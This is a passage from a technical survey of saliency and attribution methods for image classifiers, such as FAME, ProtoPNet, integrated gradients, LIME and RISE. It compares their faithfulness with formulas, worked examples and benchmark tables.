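Zhang and Günther examined single images in *FAME* (2026). They asked which pixels would have to change for a grid cell to contain nothing at all. Their method comes from an adversarial attack, a technique for making small changes to an image that alter a network's output. Starting from the original image $x$, it repeats the following update 500 times:

$$\bar{x} \leftarrow \bar{x} - \frac{1}{255}\cdot\frac{\nabla}{\max|\nabla|}, \qquad \nabla = \frac{\partial\, \|a_{ij}(\bar{x})\|_1}{\partial \bar{x}}$$

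Here $a_{ij}$ is the list of activations at cell $(i,j)$ and $\|a_{ij}\|_1$ is the sum of their absolute values. Each step changes every pixel's value in the direction that lowers this sum, and the most affected pixel changes by one grey level. After a slight blur, the difference $|\bar{x}-x|$ shows where the image had to change.

When ResNet-101 processed a photograph of a bear, some cells of the 7 by 7 grid depended on a small part such as the head or an ear, while others depended on large areas of the body and the background. The same method revealed the shift towards the middle of the face in the two deeper face recognition networks.

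A shift is a more serious problem than a wide field, because blurring the heatmap can account for the width but cannot correct scores that belong somewhere else. But the evidence for shifts is mainly visual. *FAME* shows maps for a handful of photographs and does not measure how far the changed pixels lie from the cell, or how often they lie outside the square beneath it. The method also finds only one way of silencing a cell, and an attack may use pixels that contribute little to the cell in the unaltered image. The maps are enough to refute the strict assumption, but they don't show how large the error of a typical heatmap is.

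### FAME as an explanation method

The same procedure can explain a label if the update lowers the class logit instead of one cell's activations. The changed pixels then form a heatmap at full resolution, so there is no grid to enlarge. Zhang and Günther compared these heatmaps with activation-based ones on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured the overlap with hand-drawn boxes at three heatmap thresholds. They also ran ROAD, a test that removes pixels and fills them in from their neighbours. A higher ROAD score means that the network's performance falls faster.

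| Measure | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM, element-wise | HiResCAM | FullGradCAM | FAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, threshold 0.3 (%) | 38.76 | 40.15 | 38.76 | 48.81 | 46.09 |
| Overlap, threshold 0.5 (%) | 23.38 | 24.40 | 23.38 | 33.05 | 29.09 |
| Overlap, threshold 0.7 (%) | 10.24 | 10.70 | 10.24 | 13.14 | 10.79 |
| ROAD, 10% removed | 0.2665 | 0.2518 | 0.2665 | 0.2527 | 0.4253 |
| ROAD, 30% removed | 1.0354 | 0.9749 | 1.0354 | 1.0200 | 1.1499 |
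| ROAD, 50% removed | 2.2562 | 2.1243 | 2.2563 | 2.2888 | 2.1672 |

FullGradCAM, which combines gradients from the input and from every layer's feature maps, had the best overlap with the boxes. FAME did much better than all the others when ROAD removed 10% of the pixels. Its lead over Grad-CAM fell from 60% to 11% at 30% removal, and at 50% FAME was behind three of the four other methods. This makes sense if FAME finds the few most influential pixels but ranks the rest less accurately.

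Zhang and Günther do not say which network produced the table. The Grad-CAM and HiResCAM values are nearly identical, as they must be for a network with a pooled head. The network was therefore probably not VGG19, the only one in the study that ends in several dense layers.

The removal test also favours FAME to some extent, because the method searches for the same kind of change that the test measures, one that lowers the logit. *Poly-CAM* describes a similar advantage for pixel-gradient methods, which did well on deletion and very poorly on insertion. An insertion test would have shown whether FAME has the same weakness, but Zhang and Günther left it out for ImageNet, arguing that recognising an object requires larger connected regions than a pixel-level method marks.

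The deletion and insertion tests were also run on face recognition, where the network decides whether two photographs show the same person. The score is the area under the curve of the network's accuracy as pixels are removed or restored. On pairs of one frontal and one profile view, with the deepest network, FAME scored 55.8 on deletion (lower is better) and 96.2 on insertion (higher is better), compared with 74.9 and 85.2 for Grad-CAM.

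Most of that gap comes from the averaging fault described in the previous section, not from upsampling. Grad-CAM has this fault here because face recognition networks flatten their last grid instead of averaging over it. The element-wise variant of Grad-CAM, which also upsamples a 7 by 7 grid, scored 59.3 and 94.4, so the advantage of working on pixels is 3.5 points on deletion and 1.9 on insertion. On distant surveillance photographs with the same network, FAME's deletion score was worse than that of every method except Grad-CAM.

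FAME took 2,116 seconds to explain 700 pairs, compared with 366 for Grad-CAM and 7,426 for CorrRISE, which hides random patches. The heatmaps settled after 75 to 200 of the 500 steps, so a shorter run would save much of the time. Steps beyond 300 mostly added heat to the background.

### How ProtoPNet draws a box

With Grad-CAM it is hard to tell errors of upsampling from errors in the scores. ProtoPNet, a network that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes this difficulty because its cell scores are part of the classification itself. It stores a set of prototypes, each of which is a list of numbers that describes a typical part of a class, such as the head of a blue jay. For every prototype $p$, the network finds the most similar cell of its last grid:

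$$g_p(x) = \max_{i,j}\; \log\frac{d_{ij}+1}{d_{ij}+\eta}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the contents of cell $(i,j)$ and the prototype, and $\eta$ is a small constant. The logit of a class is a weighted sum of these similarities. During training, the network replaces each prototype with the contents of the most similar cell from a training image of the same class, so that it can justify a label by showing a part of the new photograph next to a part of an old one.

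To show these parts, ProtoPNet needs a region of pixels, which it obtains as follows:

1. Take the similarity of every cell to the prototype.
2. Enlarge this map to the size of the image.
3. Keep the highest-scoring pixels. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, give the cut as the top 10%, and Carmichael and colleagues as the top 5%.
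4. Draw the smallest rectangle around them.

Enlarging the map of similarity scores to the size of the image is inexact, even though the scores themselves are exact. According to Carmichael and colleagues, most of the networks that earlier studies used with ProtoPNet and its successors have a mean receptive field of 100%, so every cell can respond to every pixel. The smallest figure was about 70%, for VGG19. They ask whether it is fair to present about 5% of the image as the source of a score that depends on the whole image. The rectangle can also be misleading regardless of the receptive field, because if two cells in opposite corners have nearly the same similarity, it covers everything between them.

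### Altering the pixels outside the box

Sacha and colleagues measured how much the similarity depends on pixels outside the box, a fault they call spatial misalignment. They define it as the largest change in the similarity map that altering pixels outside the region can cause. Trying every alteration is impossible, so they searched for one with a large effect using projected gradient descent, which takes small steps along the gradient and keeps the total change within a limit. For each test image, they took the prototype with the highest similarity, froze the pixels inside its box, and altered the rest in 40 steps to lower that similarity.

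They then compared the altered image with the original in three ways:

- The location change is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new boxes, as a share of the total area they cover.
- The activation change is the relative drop in the prototype's highest similarity.
- The rank change is the number of additional prototypes from other classes that end up above it.

If the box contained everything the score depends on, no alteration outside it could lower the similarity.

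They also tried to fix the fault with two changes to training. The first, an alignment loss, compares the similarity map for each whole training image with the map for the same image with everything outside the prototype's region blanked out, and penalises any difference. The second, masking augmentation, covers one to six random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training images.

The table gives the results on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, with a ResNet-34 as the backbone (the convolutional part of the network). TesNet, ProtoPool and ProtoTree are later models related to ProtoPNet. Each entry shows the result for ordinary training, then for the best version of the remedy.

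| Network | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy, original images (%) | Accuracy, altered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 → 8.5 | 23.7 → 1.7 | 13.5 → 1.6 | 76.4 → 76.5 | 68.2 → 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 → 9.0 | 3.4 → 0.1 | 2.9 → 0.4 | 81.6 → 82.6 | 75.8 → 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 → 30.0 | 11.2 → 8.4 | 4.5 → 4.1 | 80.8 → 81.2 | 76.0 → 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 → 20.7 | 6.5 → 1.7 | 12.7 → 6.2 | 82.5 → 82.9 | 70.4 → 78.0 |

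ProtoPNet's highest similarity fell by nearly a quarter, although no pixels in the box had changed. The remedy removed most of the problem for ProtoPNet and TesNet, but very little of it for ProtoPool. Sacha and colleagues chose the best of several trained versions using the same benchmark, so the improved figures are probably a little optimistic.

The alignment loss makes training about 40% longer, while masking augmentation adds almost no time. On the bird photographs, masking alone lowered ProtoPNet's activation change from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised its accuracy to 78.6%. On Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs, masking alone left the activation change at 28%, and adding the alignment loss lowered it to 1.3%. Weighting the alignment loss too heavily can damage the classifier. At the highest weight, ProtoTree's accuracy on unaltered bird photographs fell from 82.5% to 72.4%.

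Wide receptive fields explain only part of the misalignment. ProtoPNet's activation change was 7.0% with a VGG16 backbone, which has narrower fields than ResNet-34. But TesNet, on the same ResNet-34 as ProtoPNet, lost only 3.4%. Sacha and colleagues think TesNet lost less because it computes similarity by projection instead of distance. ProtoPNet converts distance to similarity with a logarithm that is very steep near zero. With $\eta$ = 0.0001, a rise in the distance from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the similarity from 4.6 to 2.4, so small changes in a cell that closely matches its prototype can look like large losses.

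### Whether the attack overstates everyday dependence

An adversarial search finds changes that are close to the worst case. Suppose 45,000 pixels outside the box each have the same tiny influence on a cell. Random noise raises the cell's value through some pixels and lowers it through others, so most of the effect cancels. An attack chooses the direction of every change so that all the effects add up. For changes of equal size, the attack then has about $\sqrt{45{,}000}$, or 212, times the effect of the noise. A 24% loss under attack can therefore occur even if the cell depends very little on the surroundings under normal conditions.

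The size of the changes also matters. Each pixel could change by at most 0.4, which is 40% of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and about 9% if they are standardised in the usual way for ImageNet.

Carmichael and colleagues used a test without an attack. They started from an image of random noise, restored the real pixels starting with those the heatmap ranked highest, and recorded the similarity to the prototype as they did so. The area under the resulting curve is close to 1 if the original similarity returns almost at once. With ordinary upsampling, the area was between 0.80 and 0.90 for their VGG networks, so restoring the highest-ranked pixels brings back most of the similarity. A ResNet-50 cut at its third stage scored only 0.42, although its mean receptive field (69.8%) was about the same as that of a VGG19 that scored 0.85.

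This test also distorts the image, because a background of noise is far from a normal photograph. Still, it suggests that the attack exaggerates the problem for VGG networks, and that ResNet-50 has a substantial problem even without an attack. The benchmark is better evidence that a box can't guarantee the network used only what is inside it, since an attacker can move the box without changing its contents.

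### Gaussian upsampling

A cheap remedy is to keep the network and change the enlargement. Kim and colleagues replace bilinear interpolation with a rule that spreads each cell's score over the image in the shape of the effective receptive field:

$$L_{xy} = \sum_{i,j} L_{ij}\, \exp\!\left[-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{(y-y_j)^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right]$$

where $(x_i, y_j)$ is the position of cell $(i,j)$ in the image, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the measured standard deviations, 32 and 33 pixels for VGG-16. Every cell now contributes to every pixel, and distant cells contribute less.

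The rule was tested by keeping the highest-scoring half of the pixels, hiding the rest, and measuring the average percentage drop in the network's confidence. Every method kept the same area, so none could gain from marking a larger region.

| Cell scores | Fall with bilinear upsampling (%) | Fall with Gaussian upsampling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.94 | 43.64 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.60 | 47.79 |
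| Gradient times activation at each cell | 79.23 | 39.86 |

The cell-by-cell scores in the last row follow the same formula as HiResCAM. They did far worse than Grad-CAM with bilinear upsampling but best of all with Gaussian upsampling. Kim and colleagues attribute this to smoothing. Grad-CAM already smooths its heatmap when it averages the gradient over the grid, so Gaussian upsampling smooths it a second time, while the cell-by-cell scores have not yet been smoothed. In support, they found that spreading the cell-by-cell scores with a standard deviation of 20 pixels gives heatmaps much like Grad-CAM's.

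The results fit the idea that scores should cover the effective field, but the gain may simply come from smoother heatmaps rather than better locations. A keep test tends to favour smooth heatmaps, which leave connected pieces of the picture visible. A comparison with blurs of many other widths would help to separate these explanations.

Once someone has measured a layer's field, the method adds almost no computing time, but it loses detail. Neighbouring cells in VGG-16 are 16 pixels apart, and at that distance a cell's contribution is still 88% of its peak, so two features that close together merge into one. The rule also uses the same centred curve for every cell and every image, so it cannot correct the shifted fields that *FAME* found.

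### Merging earlier layers

Early layers have finer grids and smaller receptive fields, but their features are too general to identify a class. *Poly-CAM* combines them with the last layer. It starts with an ordinary class activation map of the last grid, enlarges it to the size of the next finer grid, and multiplies it by a map from that layer:

$$P_l = \text{LNorm}\Big(\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_{l,k}A_l^k\Big)\Big)\odot \text{enlarged}\,(P_{l+1})$$

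Here $l$ is the layer, $\odot$ is cell-by-cell multiplication, and LNorm divides each value by the average of the small block around it. The coarse map sets how much heat each block receives, and the finer layer determines where in the block it goes. Repeating this over five layers produces a heatmap for VGG16 at the full resolution of the image.

On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, *Poly-CAM* did slightly better than Grad-CAM. For VGG16, its best variant raised the insertion area from 0.58 to 0.61 and lowered the deletion area from 0.18 to 0.15. For ResNet-50, the insertion area rose from 0.65 to 0.67 and the deletion area fell from 0.31 to 0.28. LayerCAM and Zoom-CAM, which use gradients to help merge layers, had a slightly better deletion area than *Poly-CAM* on VGG16, at 0.14.

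The heatmaps look far more precise than we would expect from these numbers. In one example, they highlight the individual spots of a spotted salamander. But the method sharpens the upsampled map without checking that the heat is in the right place. LNorm preserves each block's average, so heat cannot move to a distant block. If the last layer's cell on the forehead responded to the nose, *Poly-CAM* will still draw fine detail on the forehead, and the reader may trust that detail more than a blurry patch in the same place.

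It is also slow. To find the weight of each feature map, the best variant runs the network twice, once with only the map's active area visible and once with that area hidden. The five layers of VGG16 have 1,472 feature maps in total, so each image takes nearly 3,000 runs.

### Networks with small receptive fields

If each cell can respond only to nearby pixels, a box around its receptive field is sure to contain every pixel that affected its score. BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, applies this to ImageNet classification. It scores small patches of the image separately and adds up the scores, so each patch's contribution to a label is known. But the network cannot use information about how distant parts of the image fit together.

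Carmichael and colleagues built PixPNet, a version of ProtoPNet based on the same principle. They cut standard backbones at an earlier layer and compute the exact receptive field of every cell. To draw a heatmap, they paint each cell's similarity over its entire field and keep the highest value where fields overlap. The table shows results for some of their backbones on the bird photographs. The last two columns give the share of pixels that had to be put back in the restoring test before the similarity regained its original value.

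| Backbone and cut | Mean receptive field (% of image) | Accuracy (%) | Pixels needed, upsampled map (%) | Pixels needed, receptive-field map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 13.0 |
| VGG16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7 | 76.4 | 35.5 | 7.0 |
| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5 | 79.8 | 55.5 | 32.0 |
| VGG19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4 | 80.1 | 92.9 | 43.4 |
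| ResNet-50, third stage | 69.8 | 76.6 | 97.8 | 72.8 |

The receptive-field map needed fewer pixels with every backbone tested. The enlargement alone can matter a lot. VGG13's cells respond to less than a tenth of the image on average, but the upsampled map still had to restore 84% of the pixels for full recovery. Full recovery is a strict criterion, since a few missing pixels at the edge of the field are enough to delay it. The two maps were much closer by area under the curve, at 0.88 and 0.97.

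Restricting the receptive field lowers accuracy. A PixPNet whose cells can respond to the whole image reached 81.8%, and cutting the mean field to about half of the image lowered accuracy by two points. A field that large is still too big to isolate one part of a bird. A field the size of a head, around 70 by 70 pixels, lowered accuracy by more than six points. Accuracy also depends on the backbone. A ResNet-18 with a mean field of 15.4% reached only 57.2%, while a VGG16 with nearly the same field reached 76.4%.

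PixPNet guarantees only that pixels outside the receptive field cannot affect the cell's similarity. Within the field, most of the influence may still come from a small area near the centre, so the region can be much larger than the feature. The guarantee also doesn't extend to existing networks. Someone who wants to know what a trained ResNet-50 relied on would have to replace it with a different classifier, which may use different features.

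## Scoring regions from input pixels

Pixel-space methods explain a trained network without replacing any part of it, and they don't need to enlarge a coarse grid of scores. Backward methods trace the class score back through every layer to the pixels. Forward methods alter the image, rerun the network and record how the score changes.

### The gradient at the pixels

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the simplest backward method to image classifiers. Near a given image $x_0$, they approximated the logit by a linear function:

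$$z_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}\Big|_{x_0}$$

Each pixel has three entries in $w$, one per colour, and its score is the largest of their absolute values:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{\text{colour}} \big|w_{ij,\,\text{colour}}\big|$$

One backward pass computes the whole gradient map. A pixel is bright if changing it slightly would change the logit a lot, but it may not have helped to produce the label. In a linear model, for example, a pixel with a large weight and a value of zero has a large gradient but adds nothing to the score.

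Simonyan and colleagues suspected that the map might capture only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used colour to find the rest instead of simply thresholding the map. They took the top 5% of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as a sample of the background's. A segmentation program then divided the image by colour, and they kept the largest connected piece. Boxes around these pieces had an error of 46.4% with five guesses in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. The winner's error was 29.9%, but it had learned from hand-drawn boxes, so 46.4% is a good result for a network trained only on labels. However, spreading the region by colour adds pixels whether or not the network used them, so it helps localisation more than faithfulness.

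### Why gradient maps are speckled

Gradient maps look like scattered dots because neighbouring pixels can have very different gradients. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest value in each window, so during backpropagation that cell gets all the gradient and the others get none. A ReLU likewise passes no gradient to a cell that it set to zero. Neighbouring pixels therefore affect the logit through different weights and different paths, and a small change to the image can change which paths carry gradient.

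The dots are correct derivatives. They measure the effect of a tiny change to one particular image, but a reader usually wants to know what would happen if a whole feature were removed.

SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation reduces it by discarding every negative gradient at each ReLU during the backward pass. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that this can hide pixels that count against a class. Guided backpropagation also failed a test in *Saliency Maps* of whether a map depends on the model and its training data at all.

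### From gradients to contributions

Multiplying each gradient by the value of the pixel gives an estimate of what the pixel contributed:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}$$

HiResCAM applies the same formula to activations, where it is exact if only one dense layer follows. That condition doesn't hold at the pixels, because all the network's layers follow them. Shrikumar and colleagues show that the formula can fail even for a single ReLU that outputs $\max(0, x-10)$. At $x = 9.99$ the output and the score are both zero. At $x = 10.01$ the output is only 0.01, but the score jumps to 10.01 because the formula leaves out the constant −10.

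Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, takes a different starting point. It begins with the class score at the output and hands it back layer by layer, keeping the total the same. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ gives each neuron $i$ below it a share in proportion to what $i$ had supplied:

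$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight between the two. Each neuron then adds up the shares it receives. If a neuron with relevance 4 had received 3 and 1 from two inputs, they get back 3 and 1. If it had received 5 and −4.9, the denominator is 0.1, and the inputs get 200 and −196.

One remedy is to add a constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, with the same sign as the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses $\varepsilon = 1$ for the final classification layer. With this value, the shares in the example become 18.2 and −17.8, which add up to only 0.36, so most of the original 4 is lost.

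*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that LRP's basic rule is again input times gradient in any network whose activation functions are piecewise linear, such as ReLUs. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) also object that LRP can produce different maps for two networks that give identical outputs for every image. If a faithful map shows what the output depends on, at least one of those maps must be wrong.

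### When the evidence appears twice

Both gradients and patch-hiding can fail when an image contains the same evidence more than once. Take a network with two inputs that computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. This is the same function as the head for which HiResCAM left both cells blank. The function is flat at this point, so both gradients are zero, and so is input times gradient. Hiding $x_1$ gives $\min(1, 0+1) = 1$, so that changes nothing either, and the same holds for $x_2$. Only hiding both lowers the output to 0.

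Photographs often contain more evidence than a network needs to recognise an object. A car's wheels, headlights or number plate may each be enough, and a picture of several goldfish contains the whole object several times. A method that changes one small part of the image at a time could give each of them a low score, because the others remain visible.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids the flat part of the function. It starts from a baseline image $x'$ without any evidence, usually a black one, and adds up the gradients on a straight path to the real image:

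$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of zero, both inputs equal $\alpha$ along the path and the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. Each gradient is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and zero afterwards, so each input gets a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is how much the output rises between the baseline and the input. The scores always add up to this difference, a property called completeness. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 gradients, and completeness can be used to check whether that was enough.

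Integrated gradients also gives each input 0.5 for the function $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, although here the network needs both inputs for its output to reach 1. A reader therefore cannot tell from the scores whether two marked features are alternatives or parts of one piece of evidence.

The scores also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and always scores zero, so the method cannot mark a penguin's black back even if the network relies on it.

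Sundararajan and colleagues justify their method with axioms. They argue that only methods that integrate gradients along a path have certain desirable properties, and that only the straight path always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give four other sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

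But people can reasonably disagree about axioms. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives all the credit to $x_1$. Shapley–Shubik, a method from economics that averages each input's contribution over every order of adding the inputs, gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

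### Pooling pixel scores into regions

Thresholding a speckled map leaves hundreds of separate dots, so XRAI and SWAG instead pool the scores within superpixels. XRAI scores pixels with integrated gradients, pools the scores over several overlapping sets of superpixels, from coarse to fine, and fuses the results into one map. It also widens each superpixel by 5 pixels to include more of the edges around it.

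SWAG needs only one forward and one backward pass. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, in *SWAG*, compute a guided-backpropagation map $M$, divide the photograph into about 300 superpixels, and give each superpixel $R_i$ its average score:

$$E_i = \frac{1}{|R_i|}\sum_{u \in R_i} M_u$$

With 300 superpixels, each covers about 167 pixels of a 224×224 image, compared with 1,024 for a cell of ResNet-50's last grid. All the pixels in a superpixel get the same score, so one superpixel is the smallest region the method can find. Using more superpixels improved the deletion score, but beyond 200 to 300 the regions matched hand-drawn boxes less well, so the choice of 300 is partly a compromise to preserve localisation.

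Hartley and colleagues also replaced the guided-backpropagation scores with other pixel scores and measured the area under the deletion curve on ImageNet, where lower is better:

| Scores averaged in each superpixel | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| Plain gradient | 0.134 | 0.190 |
| Sobel edge filter | 0.154 | 0.188 |
| Random noise | 0.170 | 0.210 |

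The Sobel filter finds edges in the photograph without using the network. On ResNet-50, plain gradients did no better than this filter, so averaging alone does not fix a noisy map. Guided backpropagation did much better than either, which suggests it carries some information about the network despite failing the earlier test. Without superpixels, its areas were lower still, at 0.051 and 0.074. Pooling makes the map easier to read but mixes important pixels with unimportant ones.

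Colour boundaries may also divide the image in the wrong places. Hartley and colleagues formed the superpixels from the guided-backpropagation map instead of the photograph, which lowered SWAG's area from 0.092 to 0.073 on VGG16 and from 0.119 to 0.095 on ResNet-50.

### Sliding a patch over the image

Zeiler and Fergus introduced the simplest forward method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They covered one part of the image at a time and watched the classifier's output. If $x_{\setminus P}$ is the image with patch $P$ covered, the score of pixel $i$ is the average drop over the $n_i$ patches that contain it:

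$$R_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{P \ni i}\Big(z_c(x) - z_c(x_{\setminus P})\Big)$$

Thresholding these averages gives the region. Fong and Vedaldi's comparison of methods, in the supplement to *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used 35-by-35-pixel patches in the average colour, moved in steps of 8 pixels.

A 16-pixel patch that moves in steps of 8 across a 224-pixel image has (224 − 16)/8 + 1 = 27 positions in each direction, so testing every position takes 27² = 729 forward passes. Moving the patch one pixel at a time would take 43,681 forward passes. Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass.

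Patch size and step also determine how precisely the method can locate a feature. If the label depends on a single pixel away from the image's edges, two patch positions in each direction cover that pixel, and together they span 24 pixels. The heatmap therefore shows a square of 24 by 24 pixels. The central 8 by 8 block has the full drop, the blocks beside it have half, and the corner blocks have a quarter.

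Smaller patches give finer maps but may not hide enough to change the network's output. If a wheel is 40 pixels across, covering a 4-pixel piece leaves a recognisable wheel. The parts of the wheel are then redundant in the same way as $x_1$ and $x_2$, both of which sliding occlusion scores at zero.

Removing small patches around every pixel is also slow. *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (Seo, Oh and Oh, 2018) cites an earlier method that replaced the 10 by 10 patch around each pixel with 10 random samples in turn. A 256 by 256 pixel image needed 655,360 runs of the network and took 70 minutes.

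### Hiding superpixels

Seo and colleagues reduced the number of runs to 62. They divided the image into 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 superpixels, hid every superpixel once, and averaged the five resulting maps. To hide a superpixel, they filled it with random colours similar to those at the border of the photograph, which usually shows background. In a picture of two dogs on grass, hiding the Samoyed lowered the probability of "Samoyed" from 70.63% to 0.01%. Hiding the other dog or the grass had little effect.

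No single number of superpixels suited every picture. For a large violin, coarse divisions captured the overall shape and fine ones added details. The smaller Samoyed needed at least 8 superpixels. With too few, the object shares a superpixel with the background, and the method cannot separate the two.

LIME hides many superpixels at once. It typically makes about 1,000 altered images, each with a random selection of superpixels visible, and fits a linear model to the network's outputs:

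$$f(s) \approx \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i s_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if superpixel $i$ is visible and 0 if it is not. The region consists of the superpixels with the largest coefficients.

Hiding several parts together helps when evidence is redundant. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two superpixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, is visible, and 0 if both are hidden. If each is visible half the time, the average output is 1 when $x_1$ is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden. LIME's coefficient for $x_1$ is the difference, 0.5, which agrees with integrated gradients. But the coefficient depends on how much LIME hides. If each superpixel is visible 90% of the time, both are rarely hidden together, and the coefficient falls to 0.1. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LIME's samples may never leave the flat part of the function.

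LIME's regions can be as coarse as those from activations. With 50 superpixels, each covers about 1,000 pixels, nearly as many as a cell of ResNet-50's last grid. As with SWAG, the superpixels' boundaries matter as well as their number. Hartley and colleagues ran LIME with 50 superpixels and found that forming them from guided backpropagation instead of the photograph lowered the deletion area from 0.107 to 0.082 for VGG16. However, using guided backpropagation loses one of LIME's main advantages, which is that it normally needs no access to the inside of the network.

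### Random masks and bystander pixels

RISE dispenses with superpixels. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, describes and tests the method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced:

1. Draw a small grid, 7 by 7 in the original experiments, and make each cell visible with probability $p$, usually 0.5.
2. Enlarge the grid by interpolation to slightly more than the size of the image, and crop it at a random position.
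3. Multiply the image by this mask and record the probability of the class.
4. Repeat with $N$ masks, and average them with the recorded probabilities as weights.

The score of pixel $i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot m_n)\, m_{n,i}$$

where $m_{n,i}$ is the value of mask $n$ at that pixel. This estimates the average output when the pixel is visible. A threshold again gives the region.

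The formula gives credit to every visible pixel, even those that did not affect the output. Suppose the output is 1 when one particular cell is visible and 0 otherwise. That cell scores 1, while an irrelevant cell scores $p$, because a fraction $p$ of the masks that show it also show the important cell. Sakowicz calls this saliency misattribution. In an example with a dog and a cat, an empty part of the picture gained credit for "dog" as $p$ rose. The part with the cat gained less, because showing the cat lowered the probability of "dog".

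Only the random part of the effect fades as the number of masks grows, although Sakowicz writes that the effect itself does. In the example with $p = 0.5$, an irrelevant cell's score has a typical error of 0.09 after 100 masks and 0.014 after 4,000, so the irrelevant cells gradually become equally bright. Their shared score remains at 0.5, and rescaling the heatmap can subtract it.

Redundant evidence reduces the contrast further. For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ with $p = 0.5$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each score 1, and an irrelevant third input scores 0.75. With five interchangeable copies instead of two, the irrelevant input scores 0.97. Showing less of the image at a time increases the contrast. With two copies and $p = 0.125$, the irrelevant input scores only 0.23.

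Sakowicz found that RISE did worse on photographs with more objects. For ResNet-50, the deletion area rose from 0.096 with one object to 0.132 with five or more, and the insertion area fell from 0.667 to 0.600. These figures reflect more than RISE's errors, because even if it had ranked the pixels perfectly, the copies of the object not yet deleted would keep the class probability high.

Cell size is a compromise here too. Sakowicz reports that grids coarser than about 6 by 6 converge quickly but give imprecise maps, and grids finer than 12 by 12 are noisy unless RISE uses more than 10,000 masks. A cell boundary can also cut through a feature, so that neither half is recognisable alone. In a picture of several goldfish, splitting the most important fish this way made another fish appear the most important. The random cropping in step 2 reduces this problem by moving the boundaries from mask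 to mask.

Sakowicz tried irregular cells instead of squares. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, this lowered the deletion area from 0.099 to 0.092, but it also reduced how often the brightest pixel fell inside the object's box, from 87.3% to 86.0%.

### Searching for a mask

RISE draws its masks at random, but one can also search for the mask directly, as Fong and Vedaldi did in their deletion and preservation searches. Without further restrictions, the deletion search tends to find irregular patterns that fool the network much as an adversarial attack does. They therefore added a penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values and averaged the result over small shifts of the image:

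$$\min_m\; \lambda_1\|1-m\|_1 + \lambda_2\sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x_\tau; m))\big]$$

Here $x_\tau$ is the image shifted by $\tau$ pixels, $\nabla m(u)$ is the change in the mask around position $u$, and $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\beta$ set the strength and form of the penalties. The mask gives the region. It has 28 by 28 values, each controlling about 8 by 8 pixels of the image.

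The search follows gradients, so it can get stuck when evidence is redundant. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the score's gradient is zero when both are visible, so the area penalty keeps a deletion search that starts there from hiding either one. Fong and Vedaldi instead started with a blurred circle in the middle of the image, the smallest that reduced the class score by at least 99%. They chose this start because it worked best, and it also places the search outside the flat part of the function.

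The masks could distinguish quite small features. For each of 76 kinds of animal, deletion masks hid the eyes more than the feet on average. Fong and Vedaldi list as a failure a mask for a picket fence that highlighted grass. The mask may have been wrong, but the network could also have used the grass.

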